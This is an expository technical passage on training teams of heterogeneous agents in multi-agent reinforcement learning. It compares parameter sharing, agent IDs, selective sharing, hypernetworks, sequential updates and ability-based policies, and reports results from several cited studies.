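Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sort the differences into five kinds.

| Kind | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What an agent receives from the world | One robot has a camera, another only a range sensor |
| Response | How the world changes the agent's own state | One robot is slower |
| Effect | How the agent changes everything else | One robot pushes objects away, another pulls them in |
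| Objective | The reward | One robot has to reach a different landmark |
| Policy | The learned behaviour | One robot always goes left |

Differences in policy arise from training, while the other kinds of difference are part of the task. Agents with different action sets differ in both effect and policy.

The definitions compare two agents in the same state of the world, which makes some of the definitions too strict. Two identical robots standing in different places receive different observations and end up in different positions, so the definitions, taken literally, treat them as differing in observation and response. Terry and colleagues avoid this problem by testing whether reordering the agents would change the game.

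### Measuring the difference

System Neural Diversity (SND) measures how differently the members of a team behave. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, compare the policies of every pair of agents on the same observations and average the results:

SND = average over all pairs (i, j) of d(i, j), with d(i, j) = (1/|O|) Σ W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o))

The sum runs over a set O of observations collected while the team acts. W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one probability distribution would have to shift to turn into the other. Suppose for one observation, robots A and B push with force 0.2 and robot C with force 0.8. The pairs differ by 0, 0.6 and 0.6, so SND is 0.4. Adding a fourth robot that copies A lowers it to 0.3, because more of the team is redundant. If every pair differs by the same amount, SND equals that amount for any team size, so it can be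 used to compare small and large teams.

The more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence would be misleading here because it grows rapidly as policies become more certain. For two bell-shaped policies centred 0.6 apart, the KL divergence is 18 if both have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1,800 if both have a standard deviation of 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is 0.6 in both cases.

SND requires all the agents to have the same observation and action spaces, and it measures only behaviour. Hu and colleagues' heterogeneity distance covers the other kinds of difference too. Let F be the function that defines one kind, such as the rule that determines an agent's next state. The distance between agents i and j is

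d(i, j) = ∫ D[ Fᵢ(· | x), Fⱼ(· | x) ] p(x) dx

where D is the Wasserstein distance and p(x) is how often the situation x comes up in training. The functions are usually unknown, so a neural network learns to predict each agent's outcomes from its ID and situation, and the method compares the network's internal codes for the two agents. It can also combine several kinds of difference into one number.

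In StarCraft, the groups measured with this combined distance closely matched the unit types in a harder battle with three types, but not in an easy battle with the same three types, where the agents drifted towards similar policies. Units of a single type also sometimes split into roles. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of agents, from 435 pairs for thirty agents to 499,500 for a thousand.

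### What one shared network loses

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which agents that share a network miss almost all of the reward. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1 once. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time.

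With one shared policy and no IDs, every agent chooses 1 with the same probability θ. Two joint actions win, and each contains n/2 ones and n/2 zeros, so the expected reward is

2 θⁿᐟ² (1 − θ)ⁿᐟ²

This is largest at θ = 0.5, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. The best shared policy therefore earns half the possible reward with two agents, 12.5 per cent with four, 0.2 per cent with ten and about two billionths with thirty.

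The agents in this game have identical actions and rewards, so the loss comes entirely from the need for different behaviour. This game is also a worst case for a shared policy. If any even split won, the shared policy would succeed 25 per cent of the time with ten agents. In most tasks, agents also observe different things, so a shared policy can give them different jobs. For example, the robot that is further left can take the left landmark. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok warn that this way of dividing jobs is often brittle. If two robots are almost equally far left, a small sensor error can make both go left.

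Separate networks remove the limit, but the answer is still hard to find. Ten agents that start by choosing at random win one round in 512, whether or not they share a network.

### Why an agent ID may not be enough

Adding an agent's ID to its observations removes the limit in principle. Terry and colleagues start their proof with agents that never receive the same observation. Each observation then identifies its agent, so one policy can apply that agent's best behaviour. With IDs, this holds in any task. In the ten-agent game, the shared policy needs only one weight per ID, positive for agents 1 to 5 and negative for the rest. But training may not find such a policy.

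Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, tested how well training finds one. In their "blind spread" task, each agent must go to the landmark of its own colour but cannot observe that colour. In the warehouse task, each robot earns reward only for delivering shelves of its colour, and robots of different colours have different actions. The table gives the total reward of all agents. Selective sharing, explained below, gives each group of similar agents its own network.

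| Task | Agents | Types | Separate networks | One shared network | Shared with IDs | Selective sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spread | 15 | 3 | −190 | −612 | −221 | −180 |
| Blind spread | 30 | 5 | −401 | −1,438 | −547 | −372 |
| Blind spread, different observations | 30 | 5 | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| Blind spread, different observations | 200 | 4 | Not feasible | −6,825 | −4,086 | −2,523 |
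| Coloured warehouse | 8 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| Coloured warehouse | 16 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| StarCraft, three unit types | 10 | 3 | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

IDs helped everywhere, but in blind spread they closed less of the gap when there were more types and when the types had different observations. Christianos and colleagues suspected that this happens because the agents' updates interfere with each other. A lack of capacity does not explain it, since the shared network still failed to learn the task when they enlarged it in proportion to the number of colours.

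Interference can arise even in a very small shared policy. Suppose agents A and B receive the same observation, and the policy's preference for going left is the sum of one weight for the observation and one for the agent's ID. A should go left and B should go right. A's update raises the observation weight and B's lowers it by the same amount, so only the ID weights change, and each agent's preference moves half as far as it would with its own network. In larger networks, the agents share many more weights. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) measured this interference in *HyperMARL* and found that the agents' updates pointed in partly opposite directions when the network received observations and IDs together. With IDs alone, the conflict almost vanished and the agents specialised better, though few tasks can do without observations.

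They also compared network designs in two opposite games, in which each of n agents picks one of n actions. If k agents pick the same action, each of them earns 1/k in the specialisation game and 1/(n − k + 1) in the synchronisation game. So an agent earns 1 in the specialisation game when nobody else picks its action, and everyone earns 1 in the synchronisation game when all agree. The table also shows the reward agents would earn by picking at random.

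| Game | Agents | Random choice | Separate networks | One shared network | Shared with IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Specialisation | 4 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Synchronisation | 4 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

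Tessera and colleagues conclude that separate networks excel at specialisation. With 16 agents, however, the separate networks scored exactly what random choice earns in both games, so they had learned almost nothing in 10,000 training steps. They outscored the shared network at specialisation because it sent every agent to the same action, which earns 1/n in that game and a perfect score in the game that rewards matching actions.

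### Padding, masking and one network per type

The simplest way to train different kinds of agents with one network is to use padding, masking and agent IDs. Terry and colleagues describe two ways to arrange the outputs. The network can have one output for each distinct action across all agents, or only as many outputs as there are actions in the largest action set. If a drone has six actions and a ground robot has five different ones, the first layout needs 11 outputs and the second needs six. In the smaller layout, the same output may mean "climb" for the drone and "turn left" for the robot, so the network needs the agent's ID to choose the right action for each.

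Each added agent needs one more ID input, which adds 64 weights if the first layer has 64 units. In the StarCraft battle, a shared network with IDs scored 168, close to the best result of 179 (first results table, shared-with-IDs column). With thirty agents whose types had different observations, it scored −948, while the best result was −374.

Giving each type its own network stops types from interfering with each other, and the number of weights then depends on the number of types instead of the number of agents. *SHRED* (2026) uses a version of this in simulated traffic. Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists share the layers that process observations, but each type has its own memory, policy and value layers. A separate policy for each agent would need many more weights, because a scene can contain dozens of road users.

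A type with one member gains little from this arrangement. The ten StarCraft units in the table include a single Medivac, whose network would learn from only a tenth of the team's experience. Meneghetti and Bianchi (2021), in *Specializing Communication in Heterogeneous Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Agent Class Information*, gave all unit types one padded network. Only the messages between units were handled differently by type, with a separate transformation for each ordered pair of types, or nine for three types. In one battle with three types, independent Q-learners won more often with these messages than with attention-based messages or none. In another, all the versions performed about equally.

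### Grouping agents automatically

Selective parameter sharing, from Christianos and colleagues, finds the types when the designer does not know them. It works in four steps:

1. All agents act at random, and the algorithm records their observations, actions and rewards.
2. An encoder turns each agent's ID into a short code. A decoder takes the code with the agent's observation and action, and predicts the next observation and the reward. The code is the only input that identifies the agent, so it has to capture how that agent differs from the others.
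3. A standard clustering algorithm groups agents with similar codes.
4. Each group trains its own shared network.

The groups matched the true types in every task, although the agents never observed their colours. Selective sharing had the best average score in nearly all the tests. With 200 agents of four types, it trained four networks instead of the 200 that separate training would have needed. In the warehouse, using too many groups did little harm, but using too few lowered the reward.

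Selective sharing groups the agents before they have learned anything, so it cannot find roles that only emerge later. In the ten-agent game with two halves, every agent's random actions earn the same reward equally often, so selective sharing would put all ten in one group and the 0.2 per cent limit would apply again.

Hu and colleagues' HetDPS regroups the agents at regular intervals during training. Each time, it measures the heterogeneity distances, forms new groups and matches them to the old ones to decide which network each group inherits. It matched or beat the other sharing schemes on spreading tasks with 15 and 30 agents and on StarCraft battles, with the same settings throughout. With 15 agents of three colours, the reward stayed between −9.5 and −11.2 whether HetDPS regrouped every 20 updates or every 2,000, which suggests that frequent regrouping added little on these tasks.

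HetDPS trained at 71 per cent of the speed of full sharing, while separate networks reached 95 per cent. But Christianos and colleagues found that with 30 agents, separate networks took almost twice as long as selective sharing, so the speed penalty depends heavily on the implementation.

### A shared policy plus individual deviations

Groups force a choice between sharing everything and sharing nothing. DiCo, which Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, lets the designer choose a level in between. Each agent's policy is

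πᵢ(o) = π_shared(o) + (SND_target / SND_now) × δᵢ(o)

where δᵢ is a small correction from the agent's own network and SND_now is the diversity of the corrections before scaling. Suppose the shared network outputs a force of 0.5 and the corrections for two robots are +0.1 and −0.3. They differ by 0.4. If the target is 0.2, DiCo halves the corrections, and the robots push with 0.55 and 0.35, exactly 0.2 apart. A target of zero gives ordinary parameter sharing.

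DiCo adds one correction network per agent, so the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of agents. It requires continuous actions and a diversity target chosen by the user. Tessera and colleagues used DiCo's best known target for a two-agent navigation task, but found it hard to identify good targets for four and eight agents. Their own method outperformed DiCo in those tests.

*Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) gives each agent far fewer weights of its own. It splits each weight matrix into fixed directions, which all agents share, and one strength per direction, which each agent scales in its own way. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs then needs 64 numbers per agent instead of 4,096. Kim and colleagues report performance competitive with other sharing methods while using fewer computing resources.

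### Generating each agent's weights

HyperMARL uses a hypernetwork, as QMIX does to produce its mixing weights. In HyperMARL, the hypernetwork takes a learned code for an agent and outputs all the weights of that agent's policy. The policy receives only the observation, so IDs and observations no longer enter the same layer. During training, the algorithm averages the learning signal over each agent's own experience, then combines the agents' signals to update the hypernetwork.

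Each added agent needs only a new code of perhaps four or 64 numbers, so the total number of parameters hardly grows with the team. But the hypernetwork is large even for a small team. If its last hidden layer has 64 units, it needs 64 weights for every weight in the policy, so it has more weights than separate networks until the team reaches about 64 agents. A hypernetwork without hidden layers avoids this overhead, but it grows with the number of agents just as separate networks do.

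The learned codes adapted to the task. Tessera and colleagues trained four agents to reach either one common goal or four different goals. The codes started at a distance of 1.0 from each other, and the average distance shrank to 0.88 with a common goal but stayed at 1.01 with different goals. On a simulated human body whose parts are controlled by 17 agents, HyperMARL learned about as well as methods with separate policies and clearly better than a shared policy with the same underlying algorithm. Also feeding observations into the hypernetwork made the results worse.

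HyperMARL is sensitive to its settings. In a 20-agent battle where similar behaviour works well, lengthening the agent codes from 4 numbers to 64 in one configuration cut the win rate from 38 to 12 per cent. HyperMARL's best configuration won 45 per cent of games and the best shared network won 42 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

### Separate networks, updated in turn

Giving each agent its own network places no limit on how much agents can differ, but updating all the networks at once can make the team worse. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if they choose differently, 0 if both choose 0 and −1 if both choose 1. If each agent chooses 0 with probability 0.7, the team earns 0.75 on average. If one agent switches to always choosing 1 while the other stays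 the same, the average rises to 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.1, whereas always choosing 0 would lower it to 0.6. Each agent therefore has reason to switch to 1, but if both do so at once, the team earns −1. If agent 1 switches first and agent 2 then responds to the change, agent 2 settles on 0 and the team earns 2.

HATRPO and HAPPO, the two algorithms that Kuba, Chen and colleagues introduced, update the agents one at a time in a random order. A single critic estimates the advantage A(s, **a**) of the team's joint action. The m-th agent in the order learns from

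M = (product of the ratios π_new(a) / π_old(a) for the agents already updated) × A(s, **a**)

If the first agent has raised the probability of its recorded action from 0.3 to 0.6, that record counts double in the second agent's update. Later updates can therefore account for earlier policy changes without any new play. HATRPO also limits how far each policy may move in one update, and HAPPO does the same with PPO's simpler method.

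The advantage decomposition theorem, which also underlies the Multi-Agent Transformer, guarantees that the team's expected reward never falls in this procedure and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes exact advantages and agents that observe the full state. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) identifies a further weakness: HATRPO limits every agent's policy change equally, which can hold a mixed team back when some agents have more to learn than others. The paper's variants give those agents a larger share of the allowed change.

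Zhong and colleagues extended the scheme to other algorithms, including DDPG. Their version of MADDPG recomputes the actions of agents that have already been updated, whereas the original takes them from old records. They tested the family of algorithms on simulated robots in which each agent controls some of the joints. On five common robots, HAPPO generally beat shared-policy MAPPO, but not by very large margins. HAPPO also learned to walk with a simulated human body controlled by 17 agents, a task on which MAPPO learned nothing.

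Updating the agents in turn may not explain that gap. In Tessera and colleagues' tests on the same body, HyperMARL updated all agents at once and did about as well as HAPPO. Both methods represent the agents differently from the method that failed.

The table compares the number of weights, excluding biases, for a policy with 18 inputs, two layers of 64 units and five outputs. The counts are based on three types of agent, correction networks as large as the policy itself, and a hypernetwork with 64 hidden units and codes of four numbers.

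| Approach | 30 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network with IDs | 7,488 | 69,568 |
| One network per type or group | 16,704 | 16,704 |
| Shared network plus corrections (DiCo) | 172,608 | 5,573,568 |
| Hypernetwork (HyperMARL) | 356,728 | 360,608 |
| Separate networks (HATRPO, HAPPO) | 167,040 | 5,568,000 |

### What MADDPG and QMIX need

MADDPG needs no additions to train teams whose members differ, because every agent already has its own actor and critic. Its drawbacks are that the critics grow as agents are added and that each agent learns only from its own policy's successes and failures.

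QMIX can also train a mixed team, as long as the agents share a reward. Its mixing network takes one number from each agent, however the agent's network computes it, so a designer can keep the usual shared network with IDs, padding and masks, or give each agent or type a network of its own shape. Separate networks again multiply the number of weights. The usual recurrent layer of 64 units has about 25,000, so thirty copies have about 740,000.

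Mean-field methods need changes of a different sort, such as a separate average for each type of agent or influence weights between agents.

### Are separate networks worth the lost experience?

Zhong and colleagues argue that sharing a network limits performance and that padding is neither elegant nor general, while Christianos and colleagues consider sharing essential for large teams. The main drawback of separate networks is that each one learns from less experience. When 16 warehouse robots share a network, every delivery by one robot trains the network they all use. With separate networks, each robot learns only from its own experience, and rewards in the warehouse are so rare that the separate networks learned almost nothing. In blind spread, which gives a reward at every step, separate networks did nearly as well as selective sharing.

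The StarCraft results are harder to reconcile. In Christianos and colleagues' test, separate networks scored less than half as much as a shared network with IDs, and MAPPO's win rate in a battle of six against eight collapsed without parameter sharing. Yet Zhong and colleagues report that HAPPO and HATRPO, which use separate networks, matched or exceeded the win rates of strong baselines on StarCraft. They compared win rates only at the end of training, so their results don't show how much more experience the separate networks needed to reach those rates.

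Physical differences between agents don't reliably predict whether they need separate networks. Ten StarCraft units of three types did well with one shared network and agent IDs, while identical agents in the two-halves game cannot succeed without some way to tell themselves apart. The need for separate networks depends on whether agents in similar situations should act differently and on how often each agent finds a reward on its own.

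If the types are known, a sensible default for a large team is one network per type, with IDs to tell apart agents of the same type. The agents still share most of their experience, and the warehouse tests suggest that having slightly too many groups hurts performance less than having slightly too few. Fully separate networks make most sense for small teams with frequent rewards, where each agent has a unique job, as in the 17-part body. Even on that task, HyperMARL did about as well with a single set of trained weights.

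## Adding or replacing a kind of agent after training

The methods for mixed teams described so far need every kind of agent to take part in training, so a new kind of robot that joins later has no trained policy to use. An extra copy of a robot that was in training can run that robot's policy, although the policy may not work at the new team size.

Suppose three ground robots cover landmarks together, with top speeds of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 metres per second. Their owner adds a ground robot that reaches 1.8, and later a flying robot. The new ground robot has the same sensors and actions as its teammates and differs from them only in top speed. The flying robot can also climb and descend, which none of the others can do.

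### What goes wrong with an unfamiliar agent

An agent ID tells agents apart but does not describe their abilities. Even if the ground robots' shared network has a spare input for a fourth ID, that input is untrained. The faster robot could use robot 2's ID, but it would plan as if it moved at robot 2's speed of 1.2 metres per second.

Policies that rely on robot IDs can do worse on new teams even when every robot is familiar. In *Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities*, Howell, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) trained shared policies on five teams of four robots. On those teams, policies given IDs earned about as much reward as policies given each robot's abilities. The ID-based policies did worse on new mixes of the same robots with their old IDs, probably because they had memorised what each ID should do in the five training teams.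 Howell and colleagues could not test the ID-based policies on robots with new abilities because there was no sensible way to assign the IDs.

The flying robot also needs an output for climbing, which the ground robots' network lacks. Reserving that output in advance and masking it during training would not help, because it would be as untrained as a newly added one.

Old teammates can also be a problem, because agents that train together settle on private conventions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of the signals A to D. Bob then guesses the number or declines to guess. The pair scores 1 for a right guess, −1 for a wrong guess and 0 if Bob declines. One pair may learn to use A, B, C and D for 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another swaps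 B and C. Each pair scores 1 per round. If the two pairs exchange Bobs, each Bob is right about 1 and 4 and wrong about 2 and 3, so the average falls to 0, the same as never guessing, even though the players' abilities haven't changed. If Alice and Bob each use a convention chosen at random from the 24 possible ones, Bob is right a quarter of the time and the average is −0.5.

### Describing agents by their abilities

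One remedy is to replace the agent's ID with a list of its measured abilities, such as speed and carrying capacity. For example, if a landmark is 4 metres from the slowest ground robot and 6 metres from the new one, the slow robot needs 4 seconds to reach it and the new one 3.3, so the new robot should go. A policy that receives the speeds can learn to send whichever robot would arrive first, and can apply this rule to speeds that were not in its training.

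Howell and colleagues gave each robot its own abilities as inputs and, in one version, let the robots share this information through a graph network. The policies worked with new robots and new mixes of robots. Whether robots needed to know each other's abilities depended on the task. In a transport task, where each robot could observe how much material was still missing, knowing its own capacity was enough. In a task where robots had to spread out while keeping their sensor ranges connected, they also needed to know their neighbours' ranges.

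*CASH* (Fu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the robots' abilities to generate part of the policy. A recurrent network shared by all the robots encodes each robot's observation. A hypernetwork takes that robot's observation, its abilities and its teammates' abilities, and outputs the weights of the final one or two layers, which turn the encoding into an action. HyperMARL also generates weights, but from a code learned for each agent, which an agent added after training does not have.

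CASH was tested on a task where three robots put out two fires and one where four robots mine two materials. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, first with the training teams and then with teams that include robots outside the training range.

| Task and learning algorithm | No ability inputs | Abilities added to the observation | CASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, QMIX | 54 → 49 | 97 → 56 | 96 → 67 |
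| Firefighting, MAPPO | 21 → 15 | 71 → 43 | 71 → 68 |
| Mining, QMIX | 79 → 63 | 98 → 83 | 100 → 88 |
| Mining, MAPPO | 61 → 43 | 100 → 74 | 98 → 83 |

Ability inputs improved results in every row, and the hypernetwork improved them further with new robots. Results varied a lot across the ten training runs, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence.

The firefighting robots in training had capacities of 0.1 to 0.3 and accelerations of 1 to 3, and those with more capacity always had less acceleration. Each test team had one robot that was weaker and faster than any in training, one that was stronger and slower, and one within the training range. The strongest had 67 per cent more capacity than any training robot, and the fastest had 15 per cent more acceleration. No test robot was both stronger and faster than the training robots, so the results support generalisation to robots that are moderately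 outside the training range and have the same trade-off between capacity and acceleration.

Success rates fell further in larger teams. When Fu and colleagues trained teams of twelve firefighting robots, CASH's success rate with new robots fell from 97 to 33 per cent under QMIX and from 100 to 54 per cent under MAPPO, though it was still the best of the three designs. In twelve-robot mining with MAPPO, CASH fell to 71 per cent, while the policy without ability inputs reached 90 per cent.

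Because CASH generates new weights at every step, it can respond when a robot's abilities change during a task. Fu and colleagues cut one robot's speed by 75 per cent halfway through a transport task. CASH earned 11.7 points, compared with 9.8 for the policy that had abilities added to its observation. But CASH had been ahead before the failure, and both lost 3.1 points. In a task where robots sense and capture prey, CASH lost about twice as many points as the other policy, though it still finished ahead. CASH scored higher throughout these tests, but they don't show that it copes better with failures.

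### An ability that no training robot had

The faster ground robot needs only a new value for an existing input. The flying robot needs a new input, and Fu and colleagues say that CASH cannot handle a new input after training. Howell and colleagues also tested only new values for existing inputs.

Reserving an input for a new ability helps only if some training teams include a robot with that ability. Howell and colleagues set an ability to zero when a robot lacks it, so a designer could add a "can fly" input and set it to zero for every ground robot. But if no robot flew during training, that input would be untrained, like a spare ID. Setting it to 1 for a flying robot would then disturb that robot's policy, and its teammates' policies too if they receive its abilities.

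### Behaviours that do not belong to particular agents

In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026), a single network learns a continuous range of behaviours, and each agent receives a new one whenever an event changes the task, rather than keeping one permanently. An event can be a door opening, a sensor detecting a target, a teammate leaving or a robot's abilities changing.

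Each agent's output is

z = W φ(o) + α D C φ(o)

where φ(o) is a list of features that a shared network computes from the observation, and W holds the shared weights of the last layer. C and D are two small matrices that define the behaviour. When an event occurs, a hypernetwork reads every agent's observation and the event, and produces a C and a D for each agent. The agents keep these until the next event. The factor α scales the corrections so that the behaviours differ by a chosen amount, as in DiCo. DiCo, however, has a separate correction network for each agent, so an agent that joins later has none.

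The method completed at least 95 per cent of episodes in each of four tasks. In a football game with three learners against a scripted team, it came close to 100 per cent, while CASH, DiCo, HyperMARL and ordinary parameter sharing stayed near zero. The agents in these tasks were identical by default, so CASH probably had to use IDs, and the comparison is weak evidence about ability inputs.

To test whether the events mattered, Büchi and colleagues ran the hypernetwork only once, at the start of each episode. Median completion fell from 96.0 to 87.6 per cent in a navigation task and from 98.0 to 85.6 per cent in a task where agents spread out to separate targets.

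They also changed the teams without further training. Completion stayed stable when the number of agents went outside the training range, and changed little when they varied sensor range, speed or pushing force. They left HyperMARL out of the team-size test because its architecture cannot take a different number of agents. But they let DiCo's new agents copy old policies, and a new HyperMARL agent could probably copy an old agent's code in the same way. The exclusion therefore mainly reflects HyperMARL's lack of a way to generate a code for a new agent.

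Büchi and colleagues also removed an agent mid-episode, which had never happened in training. In football, they removed one at a random moment. In a task where agents hold doors open for each other by standing on pressure plates, they removed the first agent to reach the second plate. The remaining agents took over its role, and performance stayed well above that of the other methods.

These results cover the faster ground robot and the loss of a robot, but not the flying robot. Every agent uses the same last layer, so a new agent cannot have an extra action. The designer must also list the events in advance, and the hypernetwork needs every agent's observation whenever an event occurs.

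### Working with unfamiliar partners

Ability inputs do not help if the newcomer runs another company's software and follows different conventions. Research on ad hoc teamwork trains a single agent to cooperate with such teammates. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) lists the field's three assumptions: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the designer controls only one of them, and the others are willing to cooperate. In the paper's warehouse example, a robot should move faster beside a cautious robot and more carefully beside a reckless one.

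In open ad hoc teamwork, teammates can also come and go during the task. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, developed GPL for this case. It has three parts:

1. A recurrent network watches each teammate and summarises its behaviour as a "type", a list of numbers of fixed length.
2. An agent model uses the types to predict the probability of each teammate's next action.
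3. A value model estimates the learner's future reward for any joint action as a sum of one term per agent and one per pair of agents.

The learner weights these values by the predicted probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected value. Suppose a pair earns 1 for covering different landmarks and 0 otherwise, and the learner predicts from its teammate's past behaviour that the teammate will go left with probability 0.9. Going right is then worth 0.9 and going left 0.1. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum uses 50 individual values and 1,125 pair values instead of 9.8 million joint ones. The team can change size at any moment because the same networks are used for every agent and pair.

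Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in three environments. It earned significantly more reward than MADDPG and the other methods in most tasks, and did better with team sizes and mixes that were not used in training. The longer *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) also found that the value model helped the learner pick up useful behaviour from its teammates. The 2020 version assumes that the learner observes the full state and, for simplicity, that all agents have the same actions.

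In the related problem of zero-shot coordination, agents that trained separately must cooperate the first time they meet. The standard test, cross-play, pairs agents from different training runs. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it on two-player Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and share a score of up to 25.

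| Training method | Partner from another run of the same method | Partners from 40 runs of ordinary joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (ordinary joint training) | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| Other-Play | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.8 | 3.8 |
| MEP, varied partners | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| ScaPT, varied partners | 20.8 | 16.0 |

Other-Play discourages arbitrary conventions by randomly swapping equivalent labels, such as card colours, during training. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret actions without assuming any convention. Agents trained with off-belief learning agreed almost perfectly with each other but did worse with unfamiliar partners than self-play agents did. Cross-play tests that pair separately trained agents from the same method can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent works with unfamiliar partners.

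MEP and ScaPT, the method from Hui and colleagues, both train an agent with a pool of deliberately different partners. ScaPT builds its pool from one network with a small separate output module for each partner, which takes much less memory than a separate network for each. In five-player Hanabi, ScaPT's score with outside partners rose from 6.2 with a pool of two to 11.4 with a pool of five, stayed at that level with eight, and fell to 9.1 with fifteen. Ni and colleagues found that a single agent trained with all the partners in a large pool tends to settle on one compromise strategy. They instead group similar partners, train a specialist for each group, and choose between the specialists by inferring what the new partner intends.

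A large pool is of little use if its members behave alike. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to describe different ways of playing a game and to write a program for each. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, agents trained with this pool scored 31 on average with their worst unfamiliar partner, while agents trained with self-play partners scored 0. Nearly all the self-play partners fetched onions, so the agents trained with them never learned to fetch onions themselves. But the score of 31 varied widely between runs (standard deviation 45), and the test partners were scripted programs, not humans.

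### Admitting the flying robot

In all these partner tests, the new partners behaved in unfamiliar ways but used familiar actions. The table lists the closest remedy for each change, assuming the ground robots trained in varied teams with speeds between 1 and 2 metres per second.

| Change | Remedy | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robot that reaches 1.8 m/s | Speed as an input | Howell and colleagues: new robots and new mixes |
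| Ground robot that reaches 2.5 m/s | Speed as an input, with some loss | Fu and colleagues: abilities beyond the training range |
| A robot drops out during the task | New behaviours after each event | Büchi and colleagues: removal of one agent |
| Ground robot with another maker's software | Training with varied partners | Hui and colleagues: 40 outside partners in Hanabi |
| Flying robot | A new policy for the newcomer | No direct test in these studies |

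The flying robot has to learn its own policy, but the ground robots do not have to retrain alongside it. If their policies stay frozen, an ordinary single-agent method can train the flying robot. This works only if the ground robots' networks can handle a fourth teammate, as population-invariant networks can.

Ground robots that gain a flying teammate after training may work with it safely but inefficiently. They have no input for altitude, so they may steer around the flying robot even when it is well above them, and they will not leave it the landmarks that only it can reach quickly. To use its abilities fully, they have to train further alongside it. An owner who expects to buy a flying robot later can avoid much of this by including simulated ones in some of the original training teams.
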